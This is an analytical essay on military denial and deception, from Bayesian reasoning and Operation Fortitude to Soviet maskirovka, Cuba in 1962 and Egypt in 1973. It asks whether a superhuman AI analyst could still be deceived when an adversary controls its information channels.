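# Denial and Deception Against a Superior Intelligence Analyst

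## What are denial and deception, and what would a superior analyst be?

States and armies use denial and deception to keep a rival's intelligence service from learning the truth. Denial blocks or degrades the rival's collection of true information. Deception feeds the rival false, misleading or selectively true information to shape its judgment. The practice is ancient, but its organised study is more recent. The CIA had no analytic group of its own for the subject until 1982, as Bruce recounts in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (2020).

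A deceiver can fool a cleverer target if it controls what the target sees. A chess master who is told the moves of a distant game by a liar on the telephone will analyse the wrong position, however skilled the analysis. Cynthia Grabo, an American specialist in warning of attack whom Bruce quotes, concluded that "the most brilliant analysis may founder in the face of deception" and that experts are sometimes as vulnerable as novices.

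Grabo was comparing people with other people. Whether the conclusion holds for an analyst far more capable than any human, such as a superhuman AI system, depends on how a deception works. It works partly through errors in the target's thinking, which a better analyst would avoid, and partly through the information that reaches the target, which a better analyst may be unable to change.

### Hiding, faking and the routes between

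The Soviet Union practised a simple form of denial from the late 1940s by building facilities deep underground, where overhead cameras could not see them. These included wartime command posts for its leaders near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow. Libya practised deception in 1990, when it staged a fire at its chemical weapons plant at Rabta to suggest that the plant no longer worked. Bruce also counts true but tailored information as deception. Such information can mislead an analyst even if they check every statement and find it accurate.

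Denial and deception usually go together. The Soviets also disguised the command sites to look from above like research and development facilities, which gave photo interpreters an innocent explanation for whatever they saw. *Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) treats the two as a single practice because a cover story works only if the truth is hidden.

Most later writers use the distinction that Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) drew in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, which classifies deceptions by their effect on the target's confidence. Ambiguity-increasing deception adds plausible alternatives, so that the target is less sure of the truth. Before the Allies invaded Sicily in 1943, British planners threatened other Mediterranean targets and then simulated two postponements of the fake invasions. Later German testimony suggested confusion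 about both the place and the date. According to a US Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, an army hopes such confusion will delay the enemy's decision, paralyze the enemy, or spread enemy troops over places that do not matter.

Misdirection makes the target confident of one particular falsehood. In 1941 Germany passed off its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain, and exploited Stalin's expectation that a German ultimatum would precede any attack. According to the historian Barton Whaley, the deception left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong."

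In practice, misdirection and ambiguity overlap. Daniel and colleagues put Operation Fortitude, the Allied scheme that pointed German commanders to Calais before the Normandy landings of 1944, about three-quarters of the way towards pure misdirection, since the Germans still guarded other beaches. When misdirection partly fails, it tends to move towards ambiguity. The target resists the false story but does not settle on the true one, which may be enough for the deceiver.

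A deceiver can influence a target's beliefs only through channels, which are the routes by which information reaches the target. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, lists officials' statements, leaks to journalists, double agents and the spoofing of technical sensors. A double agent is a spy who appears to work for one service but actually works for its rival. This is the classic controlled channel, because the deceiver decides everything that passes along it. Few deceivers control every channel, since the target can also learn from newspapers, neighbours' gossip, its own aircraft and agents who are still loyal to it.

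Even through a controlled channel, a planted signal can arrive garbled or not at all, and a target that receives it intact may misread or dismiss it. The deceiver therefore wants feedback about what the target has come to believe. Godson and Wirtz call it foolhardy to act on a deception without knowing whether the target believed it. But feedback can also mislead, because a target that realises its reactions are being watched can fake them to deceive the deceiver.

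### How an ideal analyst updates

To say what a better analyst could do about any of this, it helps to know what perfect reasoning from evidence looks like. The standard answer is Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability from the eighteenth century. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described CIA trials of the rule in its simplest form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

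The prior odds compare two hypotheses before new evidence arrives, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose the hypotheses are war and no war, and foreign troops move to a border. If the analyst judges the move twice as probable if war is coming as if it is not, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks dramatic.

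Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* works through a case with an honest source. One large box of poker chips is 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue, and another is the reverse. A gambler has one of the boxes but does not know which, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The first chip drawn is red, which has a probability of 0.6 from the mostly red box and 0.4 from the other. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3/2, and the new odds are 3 to 2 in favour of the mostly red box. The gambler puts each chip back before drawing again. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 3/2 and each blue one divides them by 3/2, so after 12 reds and 8 blues the odds are (3/2)⁴, a little over 5 to 1. Even a slight tilt in honest evidence adds up quickly, and after 56 reds and 44 blues the odds are about 130 to 1.

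Now the gambler turns away and relies on an assistant to call out the colours. If the assistant accidentally gets three in ten wrong, he will call "red" with probability 0.54 for one box and 0.46 for the other. The ratio for each report drops from 1.5 to about 1.17, and the same 12 reds and 8 blues now justify odds of only 1.9 to 1. More reports would make up for the loss, but not if the assistant worked for the other side and called "red" whatever came out of the box, because the ratio would then be exactly 1.

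### What "superior" could mean

An analyst can have better data than its rivals, draw better inferences, or have a better model of the opponent. People who imagine a superhuman analyst tend to assume it has all three advantages, which hides most of what is interesting about the problem.

Better data means more channels, sharper sensors, or sources that the deceiver does not know about. Volume alone is not enough. Up to 1962, American agencies had received more than 200 reports from agents and refugees of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. Zlotnick describes a 1967 CIA exercise that ran the 1962 evidence through a Bayesian model. The odds against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles to Cuba started at ten to one in January, fell to three to one by mid-September, and were even by the end of the first week of October. The evidence had improved the estimate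 but left the question open until photographs settled it.

Better inference means learning more from the same data, and people learn much less from it than they could. In experiments at the University of Michigan, subjects read a scenario event by event and judged how much more likely each event was under various war hypotheses than under peace. When their judgments, multiplied together, implied odds of 19 to 1 for a war (95 per cent), they typically estimated 2 to 1 (67 per cent). Heuer found that working analysts were also slow to revise their views. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, American analysts hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never weighed the accumulated evidence as a whole, a mistake that a machine keeping a simple running tally would have avoided.

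However, better inference makes an analyst easier to mislead if the analyst doesn't suspect deception. These calculations assume the evidence is genuine. If the deceiver planted the events in the scenario, the flawless reasoner becomes 95 per cent confident in the deceiver's story, while the human, who updates too little, stops at 67 per cent.

The remedy is a better model of the opponent. In the poker game, the gambler needs to know who pays the assistant, how often the assistant errs, and what the assistant would like the gambler to believe. Stech and Elsässer (2004) argue in *Midway Revisited* that deceived analysts typically ask how well the evidence fits their hypothesis and forget to ask how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. In their example, inspectors detect krypton gas in a country and infer a uranium enrichment programme. (Krypton is really a sign of reprocessing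 spent nuclear fuel, but the argument still holds.) Krypton is also used to test pipelines for leaks, so it proves little in a country with many pipelines. A government might also release some on purpose, as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours. Estimating the probability of such a bluff requires knowledge of the government, because the physics of krypton can't supply it.

Even a good model is sometimes not enough to judge a single report. Stech and Elsässer note that a spy who invents an event for money and a double agent who invents it on orders can submit identical reports. Only the pattern across many reports and sources might distinguish them.

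An AI system could be far better than people at inference, and perhaps at modelling opponents, while having no better data. The clearest case is an oracle, which in AI safety means a system that answers questions and takes no other action in the world. An oracle cannot fly a reconnaissance aircraft, recruit a spy or dig up a factory floor. It must base its conclusions about a distant plant on its training data and on the documents, images and sensor readings that people give it, and somebody may have controlled the channels through which all of these came. Two ideal reasoners with the same priors and the same evidence must reach the same answer, so past a certain point more intelligence does not improve the conclusions drawn from the same evidence.

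That point may be a long way off. A system that has read very widely has a lot of information that no deceiver thought to falsify, such as facts about concrete, shipping, or a particular general's habits, and it may find a contradiction there that no human analyst would look for. An oracle can also tell its users which further observation would best distinguish between the hypotheses, though they would still have to make that observation.

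### What can come of a deception

A deception can end in three ways, so asking only whether it worked is too coarse. The target may believe the falsehood, detect the deception without learning the truth, or learn the truth.

Deceivers usually plan for the target to believe the deception, and Stalin in June 1941 is the standard example. They want that belief to lead to an action that benefits them. Daniel and colleagues complain that writers often call a deception successful when it has produced only the belief.

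An analyst can detect a lie without learning the truth, which is easy to overlook because catching the lie feels like success. Between 1920 and 1926, an Allied commission checked German compliance with the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles. As the commission was finishing its work, a British naval inspector, Commander Fanshawe, told his German counterpart not to imagine that the inspectors had believed him, saying, "Not one word you uttered was true." But according to Godson and Wirtz, the commission had no convincing evidence of systematic violation, and the Allies accepted the explanations they got.

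The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows why detecting deception can help so little. An analyst who discovers that the enemy controls a channel should set the likelihood ratio of its reports to 1, which only returns the odds to what they were before the reports came in. If five landing beaches seemed equally likely then, they seem equally likely again. To learn more, the analyst needs a channel the enemy doesn't control, or enough knowledge of the enemy to work out what it would choose to lie about. Detection may not weaken ambiguity-increasing deception at all, because the target can be certain that most of the threats are fake and still have to guard against every one.

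Suspicion can lead an analyst from one false belief to another. Time summarised a declassified CIA review of the agency's errors on Iraq by saying that the agency believed Saddam Hussein was lying about his weapons of mass destruction because he had lied about them before. The analysts had correctly recognised the earlier deception, but they were wrong about what he still had to hide. Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten intelligence windfalls, half of them genuine and half planted, in which the targets accepted all five plants and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true. Ten cases are very few, but the pattern suggests that wariness is not enough.

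At Rabta the target did learn the truth. In March 1990 an analyst who had just taken a CIA course on deception found that the burn marks on the factory walls were paint and that the smoke had come from burning tyres. The Libyans had even sent ambulances. The plant was intact and still making chemical weapons, and knowing this was much more useful than knowing that the Libyans had lied about a fire.

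Learning the truth late may be no better than never learning it. The Soviet Union began building the command sites in the late 1940s, but US Air Force analysts saw through their disguise only in the early 1980s, after comparing ten years of overhead imagery. Daniel and colleagues observe that events eventually expose almost every deception, but the deceiver needs the lie to last only until it has achieved its purpose.

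## How did Operation Fortitude mislead German intelligence?

Eisenhower's staff expected the armies landing in Normandy in June 1944 to need fourteen days to build a beachhead strong enough to attack from. Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception plan, had to keep German divisions elsewhere for those two weeks, above all the large force around Calais (Scott Farquhar, in *Weaving the Tangled Web*, ed. Rein, 2018).

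### The false story

The London Controlling Section, a small deception staff that served Churchill's War Cabinet, had an outline of the deception plan ready around Christmas 1943. Eisenhower's headquarters took over the part covering north-west Europe and split it in two. Fortitude North was meant to convince the Germans that a British Fourth Army in Scotland was preparing to invade Norway. Fortitude South was meant to convince them that the main Allied army would land in mid-July in the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest.

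The southern story also covered the period after 6 June. Once troops were ashore in Normandy, the Allies would present that landing as a diversion to draw German reserves away from Calais, where the main attack would supposedly come about 45 days later. This made the story very hard to refute, because a German analyst would expect a big landing in Normandy whether it was the real invasion or a diversion, so the landing itself barely counted against the story.

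The deceivers needed an army that could plausibly carry out the second attack. German intelligence already knew of an American ground headquarters in England that handled administration and training. The deceivers built this up into the First United States Army Group, or FUSAG, a force of about 150,000 men in the south-east. They put it under George Patton, whom the Germans considered the most capable Allied commander. Some of its divisions were fictitious, while others were newly arrived American and Canadian divisions that joined FUSAG on paper, received a bombastic welcome from Patton, and then quietly moved to Montgomery's command for Normandy. They left a paper trail for the Germans to find.

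### Spies, radio and dummy boats

By 1944, according to Farquhar, Germany could learn about the forces in Britain only from spies and intercepted radio traffic, because Allied fighters blocked almost all German air reconnaissance. The British controlled all the spies and could broadcast whatever they wanted the Germans to intercept.

The British had taken over Germany's spies with surprising ease. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) counts 21 agents whom Germany sent ahead of its planned invasion of Britain in 1940. Twenty surrendered or were captured, and the other committed suicide. German controllers had unwittingly helped the British by telling each newcomer to contact an agent already in place, because those agents were working for MI5, the British security service. The Twenty Committee (XX in Roman numerals, hence "double cross") then decided what each double agent could report.

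The most important double agent, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol whom the British code-named Garbo, began deceiving the Germans on his own. He persuaded German officers in Madrid to take him on as a spy in Britain, but went only as far as Lisbon, where he made up reports using a map, a tourist guide and a couple of reference books. One report described a large convoy sailing from Liverpool to Malta. The British, who were reading German signals, learned that submarines were preparing to attack a convoy that did not exist. When Pujol showed the message to a British officer, they realised how completely the Germans trusted him. In London, Pujol built up a network of 27 imaginary sub-agents. He could blame them for false reports, and his handlers could remove an inconvenient one by inventing an arrest or a fatal illness.

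His main colleague was Brutus, a Polish air force officer named Roman Garby-Czerniawski, whom the Germans had captured, recruited and smuggled into England. In his reports, Brutus claimed to be a liaison officer at FUSAG's headquarters and described Patton's army as an insider.

The radio traffic began on 24 April 1944. Small teams of signallers spread across south-east England and imitated the headquarters of divisions, corps and armies. They first used scripts and later sent lightly edited versions of real messages from Montgomery's units, which stayed off the air and communicated by telephone and messenger.

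Engineers also moored hundreds of dummy landing craft around Dover. Dummy equipment is the best-known part of Fortitude but may have mattered least. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *D-Day's Bodyguard of Lies* (2024) notes lasting doubts that any German ever saw the inflatable equipment. Allied aircraft also carried out real attacks on the Pas de Calais, bombing it about four times as heavily as Normandy, and flew about twice as many photographic missions over it. A German officer who counted the craters accurately would still have drawn the wrong conclusion about where the Allies planned to land.

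### How German analysts built the picture

Very few of these messages stated the false conclusion outright. In 1941 and 1942 Garbo's German controllers had repeatedly told him to leave out his own opinions and third-hand gossip, and to send dates, unit names, uniforms and gun positions. J. C. Masterman, the Oxford don who chaired the Twenty Committee, saw that this suited the deceivers. A German staff officer would distrust a story about what a minister had let slip about Norway, but if he read that a division had moved to a northern port and been issued arctic clothing, he would work out the destination himself.

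The agents in Scotland described shoulder badges and named towns. They reported that the 52nd Lowland Division, which was real, was training with crampons. In late April Garbo reported that two American divisions, the 6th Armored and the 28th, were near Dover. Brutus said the same a few days later, and German analysts treated the move as confirmed. The divisions were actually in Wales and Wiltshire.

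As the war went on, Garbo's German controllers stopped objecting to his opinions. By the spring of 1944, he could send them a conclusion as well as the evidence for it. They were telling him that he was the best judge of how to run his network, and they welcomed the secrets that his imaginary girlfriend at the War Ministry supposedly let slip.

The deception mainly led the Germans to overestimate the number of Allied divisions in Britain. Tavares, who draws on the official historian Michael Howard, gives the German estimate for January 1944 as 55 divisions, when there were 37. By May the estimate was 79, when there were 52. Both estimates were too high by about half. Other figures differ, partly because they count different things. Tavares also mentions a German belief that as many as 90 divisions were available for the invasion, when there were 44, while NDU Press (2021) reports German estimates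 of the invading force that ranged from 10 divisions to 70. The Germans clearly had no single agreed number, but the inflated estimates made a second invasion plausible. About eight divisions landed on 6 June. More than forty actually remained in Britain, but the Allies were going to need those in Normandy. If they had had as many divisions as the inflated estimates suggested, they could have supplied Normandy and still mounted another invasion.

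### How the Allies knew whether it was working

Tavares calls Fortitude a "closed loop" because the British could see what became of their reports. Garbo sent a message to Madrid, Madrid passed it to Berlin by radio, and Berlin sent its assessment to commanders in the field. The Germans enciphered these signals on the Enigma machine, which they thought unbreakable, but British codebreakers read many of them about as fast as the recipients did. An agent could then disown a report that Berlin doubted, and other agents could add to one that it believed. The German controllers also sent their spies questionnaires, which showed the British what German intelligence wanted to know and, by omission, what it thought it already knew.

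The deceivers often learned from decrypts that they hardly needed to invent anything. The Germans already believed in a full British army in the north with an American corps attached, so the agents reported that its headquarters was in Edinburgh. The decrypts also showed that the Germans thought, correctly, that the invasion was waiting for more landing craft and better-trained American troops. The deceivers emphasised both needs to make the invasion seem further off.

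The Allies also read Japanese diplomatic traffic, which gave them an account of Hitler's own views. On 27 May Hitler met the Japanese ambassador, Hiroshi Oshima, who reported the conversation by coded telegram. According to Unseen Histories' *Double Crossing Hitler*, Hitler said he fully expected an invasion in the Pas de Calais and would not move troops from there even if a preliminary attack came in Normandy or Brittany. After the landings, the Japanese military attaché told Tokyo that the German high command still regarded Normandy as one of several assaults.

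The Germans did not know that the Allies were watching their reactions, so they had no reason to fake them. But good feedback did not guarantee success. In 1943 much the same people, with the same double agents and decrypts, had tried to convince the Germans that a cross-Channel attack was coming that year, and failed. Perhaps the 1944 deception worked because an invasion really was coming, so the planners could build the false details around something true.

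### Norway

Fortitude North shows how feedback can mislead the deceiver. The Allies simulated the radio traffic of an army in Scotland for German listening units in Norway to pick up. But according to Tavares, who cites the historian David Kahn, those units had gone to Finland to listen to the Russians, so they missed much of the simulated traffic.

To London, the plan still appeared to have worked, because the German garrison in Norway stayed there. Farquhar puts the garrison at 400,000 men from all the services, including twelve divisions, and credits the deception, which took fewer than 500 Allied troops, with helping to keep them there. But Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, told interrogators after the war that Hitler had always feared an invasion of Scandinavia. Jodl put the garrison at 250,000 troops, 150,000 of whom were there in case of a landing.

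The German garrison in Norway would very probably have stayed whether the Germans believed the story or had never heard of it. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and the Allies learned almost nothing about their deception from watching the garrison. They had some better evidence in the anxious questions Germany sent in response to the spies' reports from Scotland. These showed that somebody was reading the reports, but the questions were about possible landings in the German Bight, Denmark and southern Sweden, not Norway.

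Tavares nevertheless counts Fortitude North as at least a partial success because the troops stayed out of France. That is a fair way to judge a war plan, since the Allies got what they wanted, but it doesn't show that the plan deceived anyone.

### The weeks after 6 June

The Allies could not hide an invasion fleet on the day it sailed, so they let Garbo report it. He told Madrid to stand by at three in the morning for an urgent message, late enough that the first troops would be on the beaches by the time Berlin had deciphered it. Madrid did not forward the message until 6.08. The warning did the Allies no harm and raised Garbo's standing with the Germans.

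Just before midnight on 8 June, Garbo, a double agent the Germans trusted, reported that he had consulted his agents and concluded that Normandy was "a diversionary maneuver designed to draw off enemy reserves". He said the main attack would probably come in the Pas de Calais, basing this on the troops still waiting in south-east England. Jodl gave Hitler a copy of the report at about 10 p.m. on 9 June. By 7:30 the next morning, Hitler had cancelled the orders sending reinforcements to Normandy, and the 1st SS Panzer Division stopped.

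Four other armoured and motorised divisions reached the battle, but according to Tavares seven offensive divisions stayed back to defend the Pas de Calais. On 19 June Erwin Rommel, who commanded the German armies along the Channel, was still worried about a second landing further north. The halted panzer division had reached the Paris area by about the 26th, so the order of 10 June delayed it by roughly two weeks. The infantry of the Fifteenth Army, which held the Calais coast, waited much longer. When Patton took command of an army in Normandy, the deceivers had to explain why he had left FUSAG. Garbo reported that the Normandy landing, supposedly a diversion, had gone better than expected and that the Allies had decided to exploit it.

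On 21 July, 45 days after D-Day, German headquarters judged a second landing less probable. By 27 July it no longer expected one, and the Fifteenth Army's infantry began to move. The deception had lasted seven weeks, though the planners had needed only two.

### How much did Fortitude change?

Howard called Fortitude "perhaps the most complex and successful deception operation" in history, as quoted in Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies*. Tavares suggests that Germany quite possibly lost the war because of it. Both accounts draw heavily on the people who ran the operation. Roger Hesketh, whose history Tavares cites throughout, served on Eisenhower's deception staff, and his book *Fortitude* began as an internal government report at the end of the war, according to Publishers Weekly's review. Garbo's case officer wrote another of the main sources. These men knew the files better than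 anyone, but they had no reason to play down their achievement.

In *D-Day Deception* (Stackpole Books, 2009), the historian Mary Kathryn Barbier re-examined the evidence and concluded that other factors mattered at least as much as the deception, and that the landings could have succeeded without it.

HistoryNet summarises her two main arguments. The first is that Allied bombing had wrecked the French railways and roads so badly that the Fifteenth Army could not have reached Normandy in time, whatever Hitler wanted. The second is that the Germans had expected a landing at Calais from the start, so Garbo at best reinforced what they already thought.

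English Heritage's *D-Day Deception* describes the plan's aim as reinforcing the Germans' existing belief that the invasion would come at Calais. That belief does not by itself explain why they still expected an invasion there after the Allies had landed in Normandy. They also had to believe that the Allies had a second army, and the agents and radio teams had convinced them of this.

The transport argument is stronger but incomplete. Four mobile divisions got through, and bombing cannot explain why Hitler cancelled an order that had already set a fifth in motion. The infantry's delay is harder to explain. The infantry moved as soon as the Germans stopped expecting a second landing, which suggests that the expectation had been holding it back. But the Americans had begun their breakout from Normandy on 25 July, and by then the German commander in the west was desperate enough to have taken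 the troops anyway.

Garbo's message of 8 June probably gets too much credit. Hitler had told Oshima twelve days earlier how he would respond if the Allies landed in Normandy first, and he responded that way. At about the same time as Garbo's message, two German sources in Stockholm who were not under British control also reported that further landings were coming. Fortitude very likely prolonged the German hesitation, by weeks for some divisions, but nobody can say with much confidence that the invasion would have failed without it.

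### What a better analyst in Berlin could have concluded

German intelligence made many avoidable mistakes. The Abwehr, the military intelligence service that ran the spies, passed their reports to the armed services, which had no proper way to check their reliability. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes Howard's description of Abwehr officers in pleasant neutral cities who felt they were justifying their posts as long as they supplied some information. One officer told his interrogators that an agent under enemy control was better than none.

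A single tireless and disinterested analyst who had read all the files would have found several reasons to doubt the spies. Garbo's reporting had once sent submarines after a convoy that nobody ever found, and his best warning had come too late to use. Poorly prepared agents had survived for years in a country at war. The Abwehr also knew that an enemy could control a whole network, because it had run a captured British network itself in Operation Nordpol. None of these facts is conclusive, since honest spies also make mistakes and send late messages, but a careful analyst would have weighed them together.

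The suspicion would have mattered because the reports supported one another. Garbo's description of FUSAG matched the radio intercepts almost perfectly, which reassured the high command. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds on whether FUSAG is real, and judges that Garbo's reports, Brutus's reports and the radio traffic are each three times as likely if it is real as if it is not. If the three are independent, the odds rise to 27 to 1. If a single office wrote all three, the second and third add nothing, and the odds are only 3 to 1. If that office is British and would have written the same things whether or not FUSAG was real, the odds return to even.

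The analyst could also have tested the story against what the Germans correctly believed from other sources, that the Allies were short of landing craft. An enemy with too few craft for one invasion would struggle to supply Normandy and launch a larger assault at the same time. This weakened the story but did not disprove it, because landing craft can be reused and the second landing was not due for six weeks. Because of that delay, Patton's failure to appear in June also proved very little.

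A superior analyst could reasonably have doubted that FUSAG existed, and could have said so well before 21 July, but proving that it was fictitious would have been much harder. Without the spies' reports and the radio traffic, the remaining evidence was mostly geography, which still favoured Calais because it had the shortest crossing, the best air cover, several good ports and the most direct road to Germany. To settle the question, the Germans needed to observe Kent without the British controlling what they saw.

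Germany might have kept its divisions at Calais even if Hitler had doubted that a second landing was coming. If leaving Calais open to a real landing would have harmed Germany four times as much as needlessly keeping reserves from Normandy, guarding Calais made sense as long as the chance of a second landing was above one in five. An analyst who persuaded Hitler to lower his estimate from 80 per cent to 30 would have brought him much closer to the truth, but the divisions would still have stayed at Calais.

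Howard thought the British could carry out strategic deception only because they had broken the German codes and made Britain secure against German spies, advantages he called extraordinary and perhaps unique. Fortitude is therefore strong evidence of what a deceiver can do when it controls nearly every channel of information to the enemy and can watch the results, but weak evidence about whether anyone can deceive a rival who sees more than they do.

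## Can a side with poor sensors deceive one with better sensors?

German analysts in 1944 saw Britain almost entirely through channels that the British controlled. American analysts watching Cuba in 1962 had much better sources. They had spy planes, a listening ship off the coast and a steady supply of refugees to question, but the Soviet Union still landed nuclear missiles on the island.

A weaker side has good reasons to try deception. Godson and Wirtz point out that a state that cannot match American forces in battle can use deception to delay them, or to finish what it is doing before they react. Such a state can also learn how American agencies collect information from press leaks, spies, and diplomatic protests that reveal what satellites detected.

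### Maskirovka

In Soviet doctrine, *maskirovka* covers every means of misleading an enemy about where forces are, how ready they are and what they plan to do. It includes concealment, imitation (such as dummy vehicles and false radio traffic), feints and disinformation, so "camouflage", as dictionaries often translate the Russian word, is too narrow. The Imperial Russian Army had a school for it by 1904, according to Curtis King's chapter in Rein's collection. According to a 1944 Red Army manual, secrecy alone would not achieve surprise, and officers also had to give the enemy something false to look at.

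That summer the Red Army planned to destroy Army Group Centre, a German force of about 850,000 men in Belorussia. It first had to bring in more than 400,000 men and 3,000 tanks and assault guns without revealing the scale of the build-up. One army group's orders allowed movement only between ten at night and four in the morning. Arriving units stayed at least 50 kilometres from the front until the last week, and entered their attack positions in the last night or two. New artillery did not fire. Tank officers who went forward to look at the ground had to leave their distinctive uniforms behind, and staff officers flew over their own lines every day to check what a German pilot would see.

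A sudden radio silence can give away an offensive. Soviet commanders avoided this by keeping radio traffic low along the whole front nearly all the time, so silence in Belorussia was about as likely whether or not an attack was coming.

The Soviets also gave the Germans a false picture. The Germans expected the main attack to come in northern Ukraine, led by tank armies. The Soviets therefore left most of their tank armies' headquarters in Ukraine, short of tanks but sending their usual radio messages, while secretly moving the Fifth Guards Tank Army to Belorussia. They ordered an army group further south to simulate an offensive with eight or nine divisions.

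German intelligence noticed some of the build-up. It identified parts of a newly arrived guards army in late May and recorded further movements throughout June, but it took each discovery as a sign of a supporting attack. On 30 May the high command moved a panzer corps from Belorussia to Ukraine, which left Army Group Centre with almost no mobile reserve. The Soviet offensive began on 22 June, with an advantage of ten to one or more in the breakthrough sectors, and reached Minsk on 3 July.

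Belorussia shows how maskirovka worked, but Germany no longer had better reconnaissance than the Soviet Union by then. Korea was a harder test because American aircraft controlled the sky in the autumn of 1950, and the Chinese had no significant air cover, artillery or armour. Joseph Babb, also in Rein, writes that Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu River into North Korea on 18 October. They travelled only at night and knew the patterns of American reconnaissance flights. After a short, bloody fight in late October, they broke contact and disappeared. General MacArthur's headquarters still believed that China would take no significant action, and continued the advance. By then, parts of six Chinese armies were in North Korea. They attacked in force in late November and drove the United Nations troops back beyond Seoul.

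Aerial cameras were bad at detecting men on foot who hid by day. But the staffs of front-line divisions and regiments already had unambiguous evidence of Chinese troops, which lost its meaning as officers filtered it on the way up to MacArthur. A better analyst with access to the original reports would very probably have known that the Chinese had come, though perhaps not how many.

### Cuba, 1962

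In the spring of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba. Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, uses American, Russian and Cuban accounts to reconstruct what followed. Five officers planned the operation. They wrote the proposal by hand to avoid using secretaries, and couriers carried every message because even a coded signal might be intercepted. The operation was code-named Anadyr, after a river in the Soviet far north. Many units received skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas, and one general sent to Cuba had to ask why this gear had been issued.

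The missiles travelled below deck, with tractors and lorries in plain view above them. Metal sheets around crated equipment blocked infrared photography. The troops also stayed below, at temperatures of 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more, and came up for air in small groups at night. Each captain learned his destination when he opened a sealed envelope in the Atlantic.

American agencies could see the ships but not what was inside them. By late August the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had counted 57 voyages to Cuba in a little over a month. It noticed that ships were giving false ports of departure and declaring less cargo than they could carry. Some American experts suspected that the freighter *Poltava* was carrying missiles, because it had the large hatches that the Soviets preferred for such cargo.

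Once ashore, the missiles were much harder to hide. Their carriers knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes in small towns, and troops had to move or demolish some peasants' shacks to get round corners. The Cubans responded by leaking accurate information about the missiles to exile groups in Miami whom the CIA did not trust. They also intercepted about 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles and held them until late September. When they then let all the letters through, the CIA ignored them.

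This worked because refugees from Cuba had also reported African soldiers with rings in their noses, Chinese troops, and weapons in caves. If exiles report missiles whether or not there are any, another such report has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if it is true. Leaking the truth through a discredited source can therefore be safer than trying to suppress it.

The first Soviet missiles arrived in Cuba on 8 September. Eleven days later, American intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such weapons there. The deception lasted until 14 October, when a U-2 spy plane took 928 photographs in six minutes and gave Washington its first confirmation of the missiles.

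The Soviets took great trouble to hide the missiles at sea but did almost nothing to hide the launch sites from the air. One senior official had claimed that the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. But each launcher needed a concrete slab, fuel trucks, several buildings and hundreds of metres of thick cable, and Cuba's sparse woods could not cover all of this. The troops put nets and tarpaulins over the missiles only after President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October. The Soviets also had nothing like the decrypts that told the British what Berlin believed. On 18 October, four days after the U-2 took its photographs, the Soviet foreign minister assured Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive.

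Some of the Soviet deployment stayed hidden even then. About 41,900 Soviet troops were in Cuba, four times as many as American agencies thought. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) also lists nuclear torpedoes and tactical nuclear weapons among the things American intelligence missed. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, American planes found five of the six launch positions for the medium-range missiles. If Kennedy had followed the advice to bomb the sites, the Soviets could have fired back from the sixth.

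Hansen thinks that trained analysts who were alert to deception could have uncovered the operation long before the U-2 flight. Hansen seems right that they could have suspected it earlier, but seems to overstate what they could have proved. An official inquiry in 1963 found that the agencies had never given leaders a cumulative assessment of the signs, and the later CIA exercise with Bayes' theorem reached even odds only in early October. A better analyst could have separated the useful stories from the absurd ones, since a farmer can accurately describe a trailer too long to turn a corner without knowing what it carries. That analyst could then have told the pilots where to look in September, but proof would still have required photographs.

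### Egypt, 1973

Egypt had the opposite problem to Khrushchev's, because it could not hide its forces. Israeli soldiers watched the Egyptian army across the Suez Canal, which Egypt would have to cross to attack. Egypt let them see nearly everything and gave them an innocent explanation for it.

Since 1968 the Egyptian army had held large exercises every spring and autumn. Tal Tovy's chapter in Rein explains how the exercise for 1 to 7 October 1973 served as cover for a real attack. Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September and sent many of them home on 4 October. Over several weeks, convoys brought bridging equipment to the canal and drove away, leaving some of it hidden near the bank. The exercise's official aim was to conquer the whole Sinai in seven days, which Israeli officers knew the Egyptian army could not do. On the morning of the attack, Egyptian soldiers were swimming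 and fishing in the canal.

Most of those soldiers did not know a war was coming, so they were not acting. Egypt's divisional commanders learned the date of the attack on 3 October, and brigade and battalion commanders on the 5th. Egypt's foreign minister was abroad when the war began. An Israeli spy in an Egyptian battalion would have truthfully reported that nobody there expected a war.

Egypt also knew what Israel believed, because Israeli leaders kept saying it in interviews. Israeli military intelligence held that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this "the Concept". Egypt reinforced this belief with press stories about badly maintained equipment and quarrels with Syria. Israel had raised its readiness that spring after reports of a coming attack. When none came, Eli Zeira,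 the intelligence chief who had called war unlikely, gained standing.

The deception held until the early hours of 6 October, when Israeli intelligence concluded that an attack would come that day. Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian informant close to the presidency, had warned the head of Mossad the night before. Israel's plans for calling up its reserves assumed 24 to 48 hours' warning, but it got about ten hours.

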